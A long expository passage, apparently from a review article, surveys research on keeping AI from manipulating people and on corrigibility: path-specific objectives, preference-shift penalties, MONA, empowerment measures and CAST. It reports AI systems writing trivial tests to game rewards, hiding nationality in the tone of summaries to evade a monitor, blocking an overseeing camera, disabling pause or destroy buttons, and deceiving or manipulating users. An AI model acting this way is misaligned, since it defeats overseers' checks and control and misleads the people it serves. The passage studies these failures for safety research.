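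Any real system would have to learn to estimate the five scores. Nayebi suggests, for example, using fact-checking for the truthfulness score and ordinary RLHF for the task score. For a single round, he proves that the probability of a failure (acting without approval, lying or having avoidable impact) is at most a constant times the combined error from the estimates and the AI's policy. With the example weights, the constant is 7/3. If the estimated total is never off by more than 0.01 and the AI's policy falls short of the best one by at most 0.01, the combined error is 0.01 + 4 × 0.01 = 0.05, and the chance of failure is at most about 12%. The abstract describes the error as a mean squared error, but the theorem requires a limit on the *largest* error in any situation. This is much harder to achieve, because a truthfulness checker that is accurate on average may still miss the one lie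 that would raise the AI's score most.

The extension to many rounds is far weaker. An AI might give up a point for waiting now if that led to larger rewards later, so the proof requires the loss from not waiting to exceed anything the AI could gain in later rounds. This limits the discount factor (the weight of the next round relative to the current one), and Nayebi puts the limit at about 1/3 in the best case. But raising one weight to widen a gap also raises the rewards available later. When the total includes all the weights, the three conditions can hold together only if the discount factor is below 1/11, which means the AI would hardly care about the next round.

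For AIs that look further ahead, Nayebi suggests clipping the rewards, which means capping their size. Using the same cap in every round can't work for a discount factor of 1/2 or more, because the later rounds together could always outweigh the current one. The bound on failures also grows quickly with the number of rounds. At a discount factor of 1/11, it multiplies the error by 1 + 11 + 121 = 133 over three rounds, and by about 2.6 billion over ten. The guarantee of a net benefit over many rounds requires the worst expected task utility to be at least as high as the maximum possible utility. This can happen only if every outcome is already the best one, and even then the proof holds only if the error is zero.

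Subagents inherit the five objectives, but an attacker might overwrite them. Nayebi proves that no program can decide, for every possible agent and environment, whether the agent will ever misbehave. Such a program could also decide whether any computer program eventually stops, which is known to be impossible. He argues that checking a limited number of steps is feasible, but the test in his proof passes any agent whose estimated rate of misbehaviour is below 1/4, so an agent that misbehaves in one run in ten would usually pass.

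The truthfulness objective also leaves room for manipulation. Nayebi recognises that a true message can omit crucial information, and relies on waiting and low impact to prevent irreversible actions that the person hasn't approved. But once the higher objectives are satisfied, the AI picks the permitted true message that most improves its task score, given the person's likely response. If that score measures conversation time, a chatbot can wait for approval, keep the switch working and say nothing false, yet still manipulate the person by mentioning its rival's breakdowns and not its own when it asks permission to carry on.

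## Removing the incentive to change preferences and beliefs

Nayebi's chatbot could still manipulate its user because manipulation raised its task score. A designer can instead change how the score works, so that an AI gains nothing by altering what people want or believe. Researchers have tried this mainly on recommender systems.

For example, a video service might offer two kinds of video, cooking and politics. A new user clicks on a cooking video with probability 0.6 and on a politics video with probability 0.5. But once the service has shown her one politics video, she clicks on later ones with probability 0.9. Over three rounds, showing her only cooking brings 3 × 0.6 = 1.8 expected clicks, and showing her only politics brings 0.5 + 0.9 + 0.9 = 2.3. A recommender that maximises clicks therefore shows her politics, because doing so makes her more likely to click on later politics videos.

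### Path-specific objectives

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, call part of the world "delicate" if it is both hard to write a reward for and easy to harm on purpose. A person's political beliefs are an example, because designers may have no ethical ranking of them or may not trust anyone to write one. A market price can also be delicate, because the law may forbid a trading program from deliberately moving it.

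The method takes away any reward that the AI could earn by way of the delicate state:

1. Divide the state of the world into a delicate part, Z, and the rest.
2. Choose a default action, and work out how Z would develop if the AI took it.
3. Score each possible action as if Z developed in that default way, while the action affects everything else as usual.
4. Choose the action with the highest score.

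Let a be the agent's action, ā the default action, and Z(a) the preferences and beliefs that result from a. An ordinary agent maximises the expected value of U(a, Z(a)), so it can gain by changing Z. A path-specific agent maximises the expected value of U(a, Z(ā)), which holds Z at the value it would take under the default, so the agent gains nothing by changing it. Causal indifference applies the same method to a single shutdown instruction.

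For the video service, the simplest default is that the user's interests stay as they are. Showing politics three times then scores 3 × 0.5 = 1.5, against 1.8 for cooking, so the recommender shows cooking. It doesn't score higher for making her more interested in politics. If a friend gets her interested, though, the recommender uses her new interest level of 0.9 and switches to politics.

Farquhar and his co-authors illustrate this with a robot that has to reach an ice cream before it melts. A person stands on the short path, next to a river.

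| Action | Person on the path | Person in the river |
|---|---|---|
| Take the long way | reward 1, finished | reward 1, finished |
| Take the short way | blocked, nothing happens | reward 10, finished |
| Barge | reward 0, person lands in the river | reward 0, no change |

An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river, takes the short way and gets a reward of 10. Suppose instead that the person's position is the delicate state, and the calculation holds it fixed at "on the path". Pushing the person then doesn't open the short way in the calculation, so the short way is still worth 0 and the agent takes the long way for a reward of 1.

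In a second version, the robot has a 10% chance of acting at random at each step, and sometimes knocks the person into the river by accident. The calculation then starts from "in the river", so the short way is worth 10 and the robot takes it. Its average reward rises to 1.43. Farquhar and colleagues think a designer would often want this flexibility. But the robot also has no reason to pull the person out, because the method ignores the value of moving them into the river or out of it.

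A designer could prevent the barging more simply with an 11-point penalty, but the method is meant for cases where nobody can write one down.

The method can also rule out policies that a check for instrumental control incentives misses, such as the addictive policy in Ward and colleagues' recommender example. If craving is treated as a delicate state and held at zero, addictive content brings no reward, and the only optimal policy is to show people what they like.

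### Influence by accident

Removing an incentive doesn't stop an AI from changing people as a side effect. Farquhar and colleagues therefore also require the delicate state to be *stable*, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to do harm. They compare it to a puzzle box that opens if someone presses the right spots but stays shut if used as a mallet.

Their 2022 experiment examined a case without stability. It used an existing simulation with ten types of user and ten types of article, in which users became more interested in whatever they saw. Small neural networks learned to predict clicks, and every ten steps copies of the best-scoring networks replaced the worst. This selection favoured networks whose users had become more predictable.

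Farquhar and colleagues marked users' preferences as delicate but not their loyalty to the service, since earning loyalty by serving people well seemed fair. They then scored the networks with preferences held at one of three reference values: the users' initial preferences, the preferences users would have developed with random recommendations, or preferences set by a simple rule that made each user's favourite topic slightly more appealing at every step.

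Over 100 runs, all three slowed the drift in preferences without meaningfully reducing accuracy or changing how loyalty developed. They added less than 15% to the training time. But preferences still drifted, and even a random recommender caused some drift. An accurate recommender caused more, because it kept showing people the same topics.

An assessor who checks only incentives would miss this. The 2024 paper on changing reward functions by Carroll and colleagues uses a broader definition. An objective creates an incentive for influence if *every* optimal policy changes how preferences develop, compared with doing nothing. By that definition, an objective can still create the incentive after a designer has cut the path.

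### What the designer has to know

The method requires a causal diagram that separates the delicate state from everything else, and a way to observe or estimate that state. If the designer marks political preferences as delicate but leaves out mood, the recommender may still have an incentive to make people angry.

For effects that last more than one step, no experiment can measure the score directly, because the calculation needs two histories and a real person lives through only one. The AI takes the action in the first history and the default in the second. The calculation uses the first history for the rest of the world's effect on the reward, and the second for its effect on Z. A simulator can run both histories and combine them, but its results are only as accurate as its model of people.

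Marking *beliefs* as delicate is meant to prevent manipulation, but it can give an assistant a reason to act behind the user's back. Suppose an assistant is rewarded for keeping a user's money safe, and the user is about to answer a scammer's email. A warning works by changing her belief, so it earns no credit under the path-specific score. Deleting the email without telling her protects the money whatever she believes, so it earns full credit. If beliefs weren't marked as delicate, the assistant would earn credit for warning her, but also for telling her a lie that kept her money safe.

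### Penalties for moving people off course

Another 2022 proposal leaves the causal path in place but penalizes the preference shifts that result. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) first train a model on records of what a service showed people and what they chose. The model estimates each person's preferences and predicts how they would change under a new recommender, so a designer can test the recommender on simulated people before releasing it.

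Carroll and colleagues define two "safe shifts", changes that they trust, to decide which other changes to penalise. One is no change at all. The other, which they call "natural", is the change that would occur if the service recommended items at random. The penalty compares how engaging the recommended items are to a person whom the recommender has changed with how engaging they would be to the same person after a safe shift.

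Write r for engagement judged by current preferences, r₀ by initial preferences and r_n by "natural" ones. Subtracting a third of each gap gives

r − (r − r₀)/3 − (r − r_n)/3 = (r + r₀ + r_n)/3.

So the penalised recommender simply has to please three versions of the person equally. This is the weighting that Carroll and colleagues used.

They tested the idea on simulated users whose preferences they represented as an angle on a circle. Everyone started near 130°, and people made less random choices around 80° and 270°, which made them easier to serve there. The long-horizon recommenders planned for total engagement, while the myopic ones considered only the next choice. These were the total scores when the researchers gave training and evaluation access to the true rules of how users changed:

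| Recommender | By current preferences | By initial preferences | By "natural" preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-horizon, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic, penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-horizon, penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without the penalty, the long-horizon recommender got the most engagement by driving people to one region of the circle, where they liked things they would not have liked before. The penalty kept them closer to the safe shifts. Engagement fell from 7.49 to 5.28, or about 30%. The paper describes this loss as slight, but a company would notice it. The penalised recommenders were trained to achieve the higher sum, so it shows that the training worked, not that people were better off.

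In practice, a company wouldn't know the true rules and would have to use the learned model. When Carroll and colleagues trained the long-horizon recommenders with the learned model, the penalised one scored 15.52 by the true rules and the unpenalised one scored 3.36. The learned model ranked them correctly but gave the unpenalised one 7.17, more than double its true score, so an assessor relying on the model would have greatly underestimated the problem with the recommender that manipulated people.

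The method needs an assumption about how preferences turn into choices, though not a full causal diagram of a person's mind. A bad assumption may make the model predict people's choices poorly, which a company can check. But if two different sets of preferences would produce the same choices, the company can't tell from the data whether the model has inferred the wrong one.

### Why random content isn't natural

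Ideally, Carroll and colleagues would compare how a person changes with how they would change if they could see and understand everything available and choose freely. Nobody can collect data on such a person, so the researchers use random recommendations as a substitute. Random recommendations remove the recommender's choices, but they still come from a library whose contents somebody else chose. Even in the simulation, random recommendations moved people towards the opposite cluster from the one the trained recommenders favoured.

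The video service shows how this can defeat the penalty. If the service picked videos at random, half would be about politics. There would be a 1/2 chance that the user had already seen a political video by the second round, and a 3/4 chance by the third. Her "natural" probability of clicking on politics would therefore rise from 0.5 in the first round to 0.7 in the second and 0.8 in the third.

| Judged by | Politics three times | Cooking three times |
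|---|---|---|
| Current preferences | 0.5 + 0.9 + 0.9 = 2.3 | 1.8 |
| Initial preferences | 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.5 | 1.8 |
| "Natural" preferences | 0.5 + 0.7 + 0.8 = 2.0 | 1.8 |
| **Sum** | **5.8** | **5.4** |

The penalised recommender still shows the user political videos, because random videos would probably have given her the same interest in politics. A company could weaken the penalty further by filling its library with political videos.

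The penalty would also wrongly apply to a recommender that helped a user discover jazz if a random selection contained hardly any jazz, however glad she was to have found it. Carroll and colleagues accept that their list of safe shifts is incomplete and will penalise some harmless recommenders.

### Serving the person as they would have been

A simpler option, proposed by Everitt and colleagues in 2021, is to reward a recommender for the clicks predicted by a separate model of the *original* user instead of for real clicks. The recommender then gains nothing by changing the real user, because the model doesn't change with her. It is still rewarded for choosing things she likes, since those raise the predicted clicks.

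The model has to predict what she would have clicked on before the service influenced her. Suppose half its training records came from people who had already seen a politics video. It would then predict a click on politics with probability (0.5 + 0.9)/2 = 0.7, and the recommender would choose politics over cooking, as before. Everitt and colleagues suggest training the model to predict how many clicks each post would receive if the service offered it on its own.

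A model of the original user also goes out of date. If she has a baby and wants recipes for toddlers, the model will keep predicting what she liked before. A better target would be the preferences she would have *now* if she had never used the service, which would include an interest in toddlers' food. Estimating those preferences requires much more causal knowledge, because the designer has to separate the effects of the baby from those of the recommendations.

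Carroll and colleagues outline a way to estimate how a different recommender would have affected the preferences of people who already use a service. One network infers a person's initial preferences from their later choices, and another predicts how those preferences would have developed under the different recommender. The training data doesn't include what the same person would have done under that recommender, so it can't directly confirm the prediction.

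As people change, the predicted clicks will drift away from the real ones. An engineer might mistake this for an ordinary loss of accuracy and retrain the model on recent clicks. But earlier recommendations will have influenced those clicks, so regular retraining could restore the recommender's incentive to change people. Preferences that the service never influenced can also be a poor guide to what is good for someone, as they were for Derek the reluctant poet.

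### Looking less far ahead

In the video example, politics scores higher than cooking only because the recommender counts later rounds. In the first round alone, cooking scores 0.6 and politics 0.5. A recommender that maximizes only the next click would therefore show cooking, and nobody would need to model the user's preferences.

In 2024, Carroll and colleagues proved a general version of the danger in planning further ahead. Their theorem covers an AI that can irreversibly switch a person from one set of preferences to another, and that maximises the person's satisfaction as judged at each moment. If the best average reward per step is higher after the switch than without it, a long enough horizon makes the switch optimal, because the loss from switching is limited but the gain recurs at every later step. For the video service, the switch loses 0.1 in the first round and gains 0.3 in each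 later one, so two rounds are enough.

A short horizon also rules out influence that takes too long. An agent that plans only five steps ahead can't carry out a campaign that needs ten steps to change someone's mind.

But short horizons can encourage influence too, because an AI with a short horizon ignores the long-term harm. For example, clickbait might be worth 8 to a user on the first visit and honest news 5 on every visit, but a user who has fallen for clickbait gets only 1 from each later visit. An AI that looks one visit ahead shows clickbait. Over three visits, starting with clickbait brings 8 + 1 + 1 = 10, while news brings 15, so an AI that looks three visits ahead starts with news. Avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. Carroll and colleagues conclude that no choice of horizon is guaranteed to remove every incentive for influence.

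### Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

An AI that plans only one step ahead may also be useless for long tasks. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, supply the missing foresight from outside. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". At each step, an overseer judges how useful the AI's action is likely to be later on, and training rewards the AI for

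immediate reward + the overseer's approval,

with no credit for rewards that arrive at later steps. The AI can still learn long plans, but only those whose individual steps look sensible to the overseer. The overseer must not base approval on what actually happens afterwards.

Two of the three experiments used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model from 2024. In one, the model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. With ordinary reinforcement learning, it learned to write correct but trivial tests that bad code could pass. With MONA, the measured reward was lower, but the programs did better on high-quality tests that the model hadn't seen.

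In the second, the model had to rewrite a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject it using only the rewritten version. The researchers built the data so that cash flow predicted the right answer 70% of the time and nationality predicted it every time. The ordinary agent learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summary, describing a Welsh applicant's finances favourably and an otherwise identical English applicant's with more doubt. Changing only the nationality changed the ordinary agent's decisions but not the MONA agent's. The MONA agent scored about as well as possible without using nationality.

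A monitor penalised any mention of nationality, so the ordinary agent seems to have learned to evade it. But in one run the researchers accidentally rewarded such mentions, and the agent still hid them. They suspect the model was reluctant to mention nationality before this training.

In the third experiment, an agent in a small gridworld had to push one block into a hole, watched by a camera that ended the task. Agents with longer horizons learned to block the camera and push in a second block. One-step agents didn't, but when the researchers added noise to the approval, agents needed a longer horizon to finish the task reliably.

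The protection failed when the researchers based approval on the decisions of a separate, frozen copy of the loan officer. The agent learned to pass nationality to that copy through the tone of the summary. Asking a prediction market for approval could fail in a similar way, since traders who spotted the hidden signal would correctly forecast a high reward.

None of the three experiments included a person whose preferences could change, so their relevance to manipulation is indirect. In principle, MONA would stop training from rewarding a month of flattery that works only once a user has become dependent on a chatbot, but it would not prevent rewards for a single compliment that wins immediate approval. Farquhar and colleagues say MONA can't fix this kind of sycophancy. They also expect it to rule out some excellent plans that no overseer would understand in advance, so they didn't recommend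 it for the systems of the time.

### Changes that people want

Ashton and Franklin (2022) argue in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* that preventing a recommender from changing people is the wrong aim, because people often welcome the change. They criticise the 2021 proposal and both of the 2022 ones by name. They say a recommender has to learn people's *meta-preferences* (their preferences about their own preferences) to tell welcome changes from unwelcome ones.

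One of the two authors dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them. Someone else might enjoy betting videos and wish he didn't. People also care about *how* their preferences change. They may be happy to acquire a taste by learning about it, but not by having someone instil it without their permission.

Here is how the methods would treat the two people:

| Method | Dislikes mushrooms, wants to like them | Enjoys betting videos, wishes he didn't |
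|---|---|---|
| Path-specific objective | Gives no credit for changing the taste | Shows betting videos, and gives no credit for weaning him off them |
| Penalty on shifts | Penalises the change, unless random recipes would also have caused it | Counts his initial taste in favour of betting videos |
| Predicted clicks of the original user | Avoids mushroom recipes | Shows betting videos if he liked them before |
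| One-step click maximisation | Avoids mushroom recipes | Shows betting videos |
| MONA | Can offer mushroom recipes if the overseer knows about the wish | Can hold back betting videos if the overseer knows about the wish |

The objection succeeds against the first four, which would treat these two people the same way whether or not they had such wishes. MONA escapes it only because the overseer can use information that the method doesn't supply. The DR-MDP has the same gap. Carroll and colleagues suggested in 2024 that it might be closed by letting a person's reward function score the change from one set of preferences to another.

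Ashton and Franklin suggest that, before showing an item, a recommender could tell people how it is likely to change them and let them decline, much as film ratings warn viewers about a film's content. It could also tell a user that it has concluded she likes 1970s musicals and ask whether that is right. To give the warning, the recommender would need to predict its own effects on her, which the 2022 model of preference change was meant to do.

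They concede that a recommender could get round this by changing the meta-preferences first. Once Bob had become a conspiracy theorist, he wanted more conspiracy theories and would have consented to them. So consent given after the influence has begun isn't enough, and meta-preferences need protection as well. A designer could combine the two ideas by treating a person's meta-preferences as the delicate state and leaving their ordinary tastes open to change. The recommender could then be rewarded for teaching someone to enjoy mushrooms, but not for persuading them to want a betting habit. This would work only if meta-preferences are stable enough to survive influence that isn't aimed at them. Ashton and Franklin think meta-preferences are more stable than ordinary preferences, though an event such as a chronic illness can change them.

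## Protecting or enlarging what the person is able to do

Ashton and Franklin want recommenders to learn people's meta-preferences, which could easily be harder to learn than ordinary preferences. Some researchers prefer to estimate neither. They focus instead on what a person is *able* to do, and try to stop an AI from reducing it or to make the AI increase it.

### Attainable utility preservation

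Turner, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli proposed attainable utility preservation in 2020, to stop AIs from causing side effects that nobody had thought to forbid. The designer picks some auxiliary goals, which don't have to be anything a person wants. For each one, the AI estimates how well it could pursue that goal after taking an action, and how well it could after doing nothing. It then maximises

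task reward − λ × average size of the change in ability,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Gains count against an action as well as losses, so the penalty discourages the AI from grabbing resources as well as from breaking things.

Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) point out in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* that this calculation measures the AI's own abilities. Suppose an office robot locks a storeroom and keeps the only key. The staff can no longer get in, but the robot receives almost no penalty because it can still fetch anything from the room. If it then gives them the key, it is penalized for losing its own access. The AI's abilities are easier to compute than a person's because they require no model of the person, and many kinds of damage reduce everyone's abilities together. But they are a poor guide to what people can do when the AI can shut people out and keep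 its own access.

### Empowerment

Empowerment measures control over events, and a designer can compute it for the person instead of the AI. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv defined it in 2005 as the channel capacity between a sequence of actions and the state that follows:

empowerment = max I(next n actions; state after n steps).

I is mutual information, in bits, and the maximum is over all the ways of choosing the actions.

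A light switch that always works gives a person 1 bit of empowerment. If the light does the opposite of the switch's setting 10% of the time, empowerment falls to about 0.53 bits, and if somebody disconnects the switch, it falls to 0. A switch wired backwards still gives 1 bit, because the person can learn to use it.

Because the measure uses the maximum, it does not detect persuasion. If an AI convinces someone never to touch the switch, their empowerment is still 1 bit, because they *could* press it. A later variant, effective empowerment, uses the person's actual behaviour instead, so it drops to 0 in this case. But it also drops to 0 for someone who is happy to leave the light on all day, so it does not distinguish a manipulated person from a contented one.

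*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) traces the use of these measures in assistance. In 2020, Yuqing Du and colleagues had an assistant estimate a person's empowerment by simulating random actions and seeing where they led. In 2024, Vivek Myers and colleagues switched to effective empowerment, which a neural network can learn to estimate at larger scale. Both groups worked mostly with gridworlds and simple video games. The approach was attractive because an assistant could help someone without inferring what they were trying to do.

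### Finishing the predictable part of a program

Ellis and colleagues extended the idea to language models that suggest code. Their method, called Empower, trains an assistant to write the part of a program that anyone could predict and then stop, so that the programmer makes the next real decision. It works like this:

1. Take a finished program and cut it at a random point.
2. Ask a language model how likely each continuation of the real program is, given only the code so far.
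3. Keep the longest continuation whose probability stays above a threshold.
4. Train the assistant to produce exactly that continuation.

Suppose the threshold is 80% and the next five tokens (words or pieces of words) have probabilities 0.99, 0.98, 0.95, 0.9 and 0.6. The first four together have a probability of about 0.83, and adding the fifth lowers it to about 0.50, so the assistant learns to stop after four.

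An inequality links predictability to empowerment. The information that a programmer's next token carries about the rest of the program can't exceed the uncertainty in that token. A predictable token therefore gives the programmer almost no control, and the assistant may as well write it. The converse doesn't hold, because a variable's name is hard to predict but makes little difference to what the program does. The assistant would still stop and leave the name to the programmer. The language model's own predictions also determine which tokens count as predictable, so a programmer with an unusual plan may get suggestions for the usual one.

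Ellis and colleagues first tested Empower with a language model, Gemma-3-27B, playing the programmer on 554 competition problems. The baselines were untrained assistants, and assistants trained on continuations of a fixed or random length. This is how often the finished program passed every test:

| Assistant model | With Empower | Best baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.6% | 7.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 17.8% | 10.1% |
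| Qwen3-14B | 17.0% | 10.1% |

When a larger Llama model played the programmer, the lead over the best baseline was 2 to 11 percentage points. The abstract reports an average increase of 192% over a trained baseline, but the paper's tables show the pass rate roughly doubling, an increase of about 100%.

Eighteen people each tried a Python problem, first alone and then with two assistants, without knowing which assistant was which. One used Empower, with a looser threshold of about 6%. The other was the same model without Empower's training, limited to 20 tokens per suggestion. Fourteen people said they would rather use the Empower assistant. Participants accepted 8.1% of its suggestions and 6.2% of the other's, and later deleted less of what they had accepted from Empower. More people also found Empower's suggestions relevant, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

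The Empower assistant made 208 suggestions per person, compared with the other assistant's 333, and its suggestions were about half as long. People may have liked it more simply because it interrupted them less. Testing this would have required a third assistant whose suggestions were as few and as short, but which chose where to stop them some other way. The study also didn't measure how much control people had over the finished programs, so it is better evidence that the method makes a coding assistant pleasant to use than that it protects people's control.

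### Counting the goals within reach

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, object that channel capacity has no clear connection to achieving goals and assumes people use their options perfectly. They replace it with a measure built from goals that people *might* have, where each goal is a set of states of the world. As in Turner's non-obstruction test, the calculation needs a goal-conditioned human policy, and this one accounts for people's mistakes.

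A person's capability for a goal is the probability that they will reach it, discounted for delay. It is 1 if the current state already meets the goal. Individual power is then

I = log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ,

where C(g) is the capability for goal g and the sum runs over all possible goals. The exponent ζ has to exceed 1, and Heitzig and Potham recommend 2. Someone who can reach any of k goals for certain has log₂k bits.

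Suppose there are three goals: stay as now, reach A, or reach B. With an exponent of 2 and no discounting, the results are:

| Situation | Stay as now | A | B | Sum of squares | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The person can reach A or B at will | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1.58 bits |
| Trying for A or B works only on a coin toss | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1.5 | 0.58 bits |
| The AI talks the person into A, whatever they wanted | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 bit |

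Talking the person into A reduces their power by 0.58 bits, so an AI that maximises their power has a reason not to do it. However, the first goal scores 1 in the last row only because the AI calculates the person's power while they are still in their current state. They can't stay there, since the AI is about to move them to A.

The manipulated person also has more power than the one who depends on a coin toss. This holds for every exponent ζ above 1, not just 2, because two goals that each succeed half the time add 2 × (1/2)^ζ to the sum, which is then less than 1. Heitzig and Potham want the measure to favour reliable outcomes over unreliable ones, but this means an AI could gain by replacing someone's uncertain choice with a guaranteed result that it picked for them.

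### Many people and a long future

To combine people, the objective uses

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI),

where the sum is over everyone affected and ξ sets the aversion to inequality. With ξ = 1, two people with 2 bits each have an aggregate of −log₂(1/4 + 1/4) = 1. If one has 4 bits and the other has 0, the aggregate is about −0.09, although the total number of bits is the same. A higher ξ protects a person's last bit of choice more strongly. With ξ = 2, no gain to three other people who have 1 bit each can make up for taking one person from 1 bit to 0.

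The next step combines power at different moments in much the same way, with less weight on later ones, so a steady level of power scores higher than a high level followed by none. Another parameter makes the AI averse to uncertainty about how things will turn out. The result, L, is the long-term aggregate power that the AI tries to increase.

The AI chooses among actions probabilistically, favoring those that score higher. If one action is worth 1 bit more than another, the AI is 2^β times as likely to choose it, where the designer sets β. With β = 3, it is eight times as likely. Heitzig and Potham don't want the AI always to take the top-scoring action, because their measure will miss some aspects of power and the AI's model of the world will contain errors, and these faults can make an action score highest.

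### What is proved and what is argued

Heitzig and Potham prove that certain requirements determine the form of the sums and logarithms above. For example, if a person's power across two unconnected situations should be the sum of their power in each, and reliable goals should count for more than unreliable ones, then individual power must be the logarithm of a sum whose terms are raised to an exponent above 1. They made other choices for different reasons. They used the simplest workable formula for capability, and they set the exponent to 2 so that a person with full control over k outcomes scores as far above zero as a person at the mercy of chance scores below it.

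They also prove results for a few very small cases. One concerns how many options to offer someone who chooses imperfectly. If people choose an option they want e² ≈ 7.4 times as often as any single one they don't want, the best menu has six options and gives them 1.09 bits. A menu of 20 gives only 0.65, because they often pick the wrong thing. Another concerns asking people to confirm their orders. If a person makes a mistake 10% of the time and each step of delay is discounted by 1%, asking "are you sure?" once raises their discounted chance of getting what they want from 0.89 to 0.96. Asking a second time lowers it slightly.

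In the case most relevant to shutdown, the AI controls two buttons, one that pauses it and one that destroys it. For most settings, the AI disables the destroy button, because losing its help permanently would leave people with less power. It keeps the pause button working if it expects people to use it rarely enough. In an example where the AI's help is worth 10 bits, the paper calculates that people can pause it in at most about one step in 11 before it disables that button too.

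The real limit is probably far lower, because the proof uses a power of the number of bits where the paper's objective requires an exponential. With the exponential, and with ξ and the matching parameter for time both set to 1, the AI in that example would disable the pause button if it expected pauses in more than about one in 1,000 steps. If its help were worth only 2 bits, it would tolerate pauses in up to about a third of steps. An AI with this objective would therefore tolerate fewer pauses as people came to rely on it more.

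Heitzig and Potham argue for their other predictions without proving them, including that the AI will follow social norms and share resources fairly. They report no experiments and plan to test the approach in a companion paper.

### When the model of people is wrong

In the three-goal example, the AI lost something by talking the person into A only because, in its model of human behaviour, a persuaded person stops trying for B. With a model in which people always pursue their goals, B would have kept its score of 1, the person's power would have stayed at 1.58 bits, and the AI would have lost nothing by the manipulation. Heitzig and Potham warn that training could produce "convenient" but inaccurate models, particularly of human behaviour.

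The choice of goals can also distort the measure. If the list contains 100 flavours of ice cream and one entry for leaving the country, taking away the right to leave counts as a loss of log₂101 − log₂100, or about 0.014 bits, which is less than the loss from removing two flavours. The modeller could instead count every possible state of the world as a goal, but the result would then depend on how finely they divide up the states.

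An AI with an accurate model can still have a reason to deceive people. Suppose two neighbours would each pay for half of a shared path, but only if they thought the other had already paid. If the AI falsely tells each that the other has paid, they get their path, and each can reach more goals than before. Heitzig and Potham say their AI might use this kind of deception. They suggest penalising it for any gap between what people believe about each other and what the AI predicts.

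### Power that the person doesn't want

Suppose a woman only wants beach holidays. One assistant can book only beach holidays and never fails, which gives her 0 bits of power. Another can book the beach, the mountains or a city, but the booking fails one time in ten. That gives her log₂(3 × 0.9²) ≈ 1.28 bits, so an AI that maximises her power would act like the second assistant, although she would be better off with the first.

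Irreversible choices raise a similar problem. If a man tells the AI to sell his house, the AI may delay, because selling ends his ability to change his mind. Heitzig and Potham argue that the AI will obey in the end, since otherwise he couldn't reach his goal of having sold the house. But how long he waits depends on the discount rates and on how often the AI thinks he makes mistakes, so he may have to wait even if he made up his mind years ago.

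They suggest a compromise in which the AI learns which goals a person is likely to have and gives those more weight in the sum. This would favour the first travel assistant. But the AI would again have to estimate people's real goals, which these methods were meant to avoid, and it could get them wrong.

### Helping one person at another's expense

An assistant that increases its user's power can reduce someone else's. Yang and colleagues studied this in small gridworlds containing a user, a bystander and an assistant that could move boxes. The user and the bystander each kept walking to new target squares. The assistant learned either to maximise the user's effective empowerment three steps ahead, or to help the user reach an inferred goal. The bystander counted as disempowered if their total empowerment over the episode was lower than it would have been with an assistant that acted at random.

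They generated 100 layouts for each of four kinds of assistant. The table shows the share of layouts in which the bystander lost out:

| What the assistant can do | Maximises the user's empowerment | Pursues the user's inferred goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push the boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull the boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box, and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

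Some of the assistants occupied the bystander's target square, or built a narrow gap out of boxes and stood in it. Others froze the bystander whenever the user was nearby. Yang and colleagues think that the goal-following assistant treated the bystander's movements as noise to be removed. The empowerment assistant's calculation already modelled the bystander as moving at random, so that assistant had less to gain from stopping those movements.

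These figures measure disempowerment relative to a random assistant, so the trained assistant can count as disempowering a bystander it simply left alone. In one layout, the bystander began trapped in a corner behind a box. The trained assistant never moved the box because the user had nothing to gain, whereas a random assistant would sometimes have moved it by accident. The paper calls this disempowerment by omission. The rates also don't show how much the bystanders lost, since any decrease meets the definition.

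The paper includes a theorem that an assistant disempowers a bystander if it chooses actions that help the user and hurt the bystander often enough for the losses to outweigh any gains elsewhere. This follows almost directly from the definitions. The experiments are more informative because they show that the choice of objective can matter more than what the assistant is able to do.

The obvious fix is for the assistant to maximise the sum of both people's empowerment. Yang and colleagues tried this on a separate set of 110 layouts. The original assistant had disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. The new objective increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 and made no significant difference in the rest. It also lowered the user's reward and raised the bystander's.

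A plain sum still allows large sacrifices. If an assistant can raise its user from 1 bit to 4 by reducing a bystander from 1 bit to 0, the sum rises from 2 to 4. Under Heitzig and Potham's aggregate with ξ = 1, the same action lowers the score from 0 to about −0.09, so the AI would reject it. But the designer would have to model every bystander's options, and a company would have to sell an assistant that sometimes puts strangers ahead of its owner.

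### Making corrigibility the only goal

Potham has also worked on a proposal that gives power to one chosen person or group, called the principal. Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, set it out in 2024. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) describes an AI whose only goal would be to empower its principal to guide, correct and control it. Potham and Harms think the AI would not need to be given human values, because it would learn what to do from instructions. It would protect itself only as a tool of its principal and would shut down when told to, whereas Heitzig and Potham's AI would usually disable its own destroy button.

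Harms wants corrigibility to be the AI's only goal because any other goal would give it a reason to resist correction. In *0. CAST*, the introduction to his series of posts, he says that training for corrigibility as one desirable property among many is probably a bad idea. He also hopes that a nearly corrigible AI would help its makers find and fix its remaining flaws, and so become more corrigible. This assumes that small flaws in training leave the AI close enough to the target to give that help. But an AI that seemed nearly corrigible might need a completely different design to become fully corrigible.

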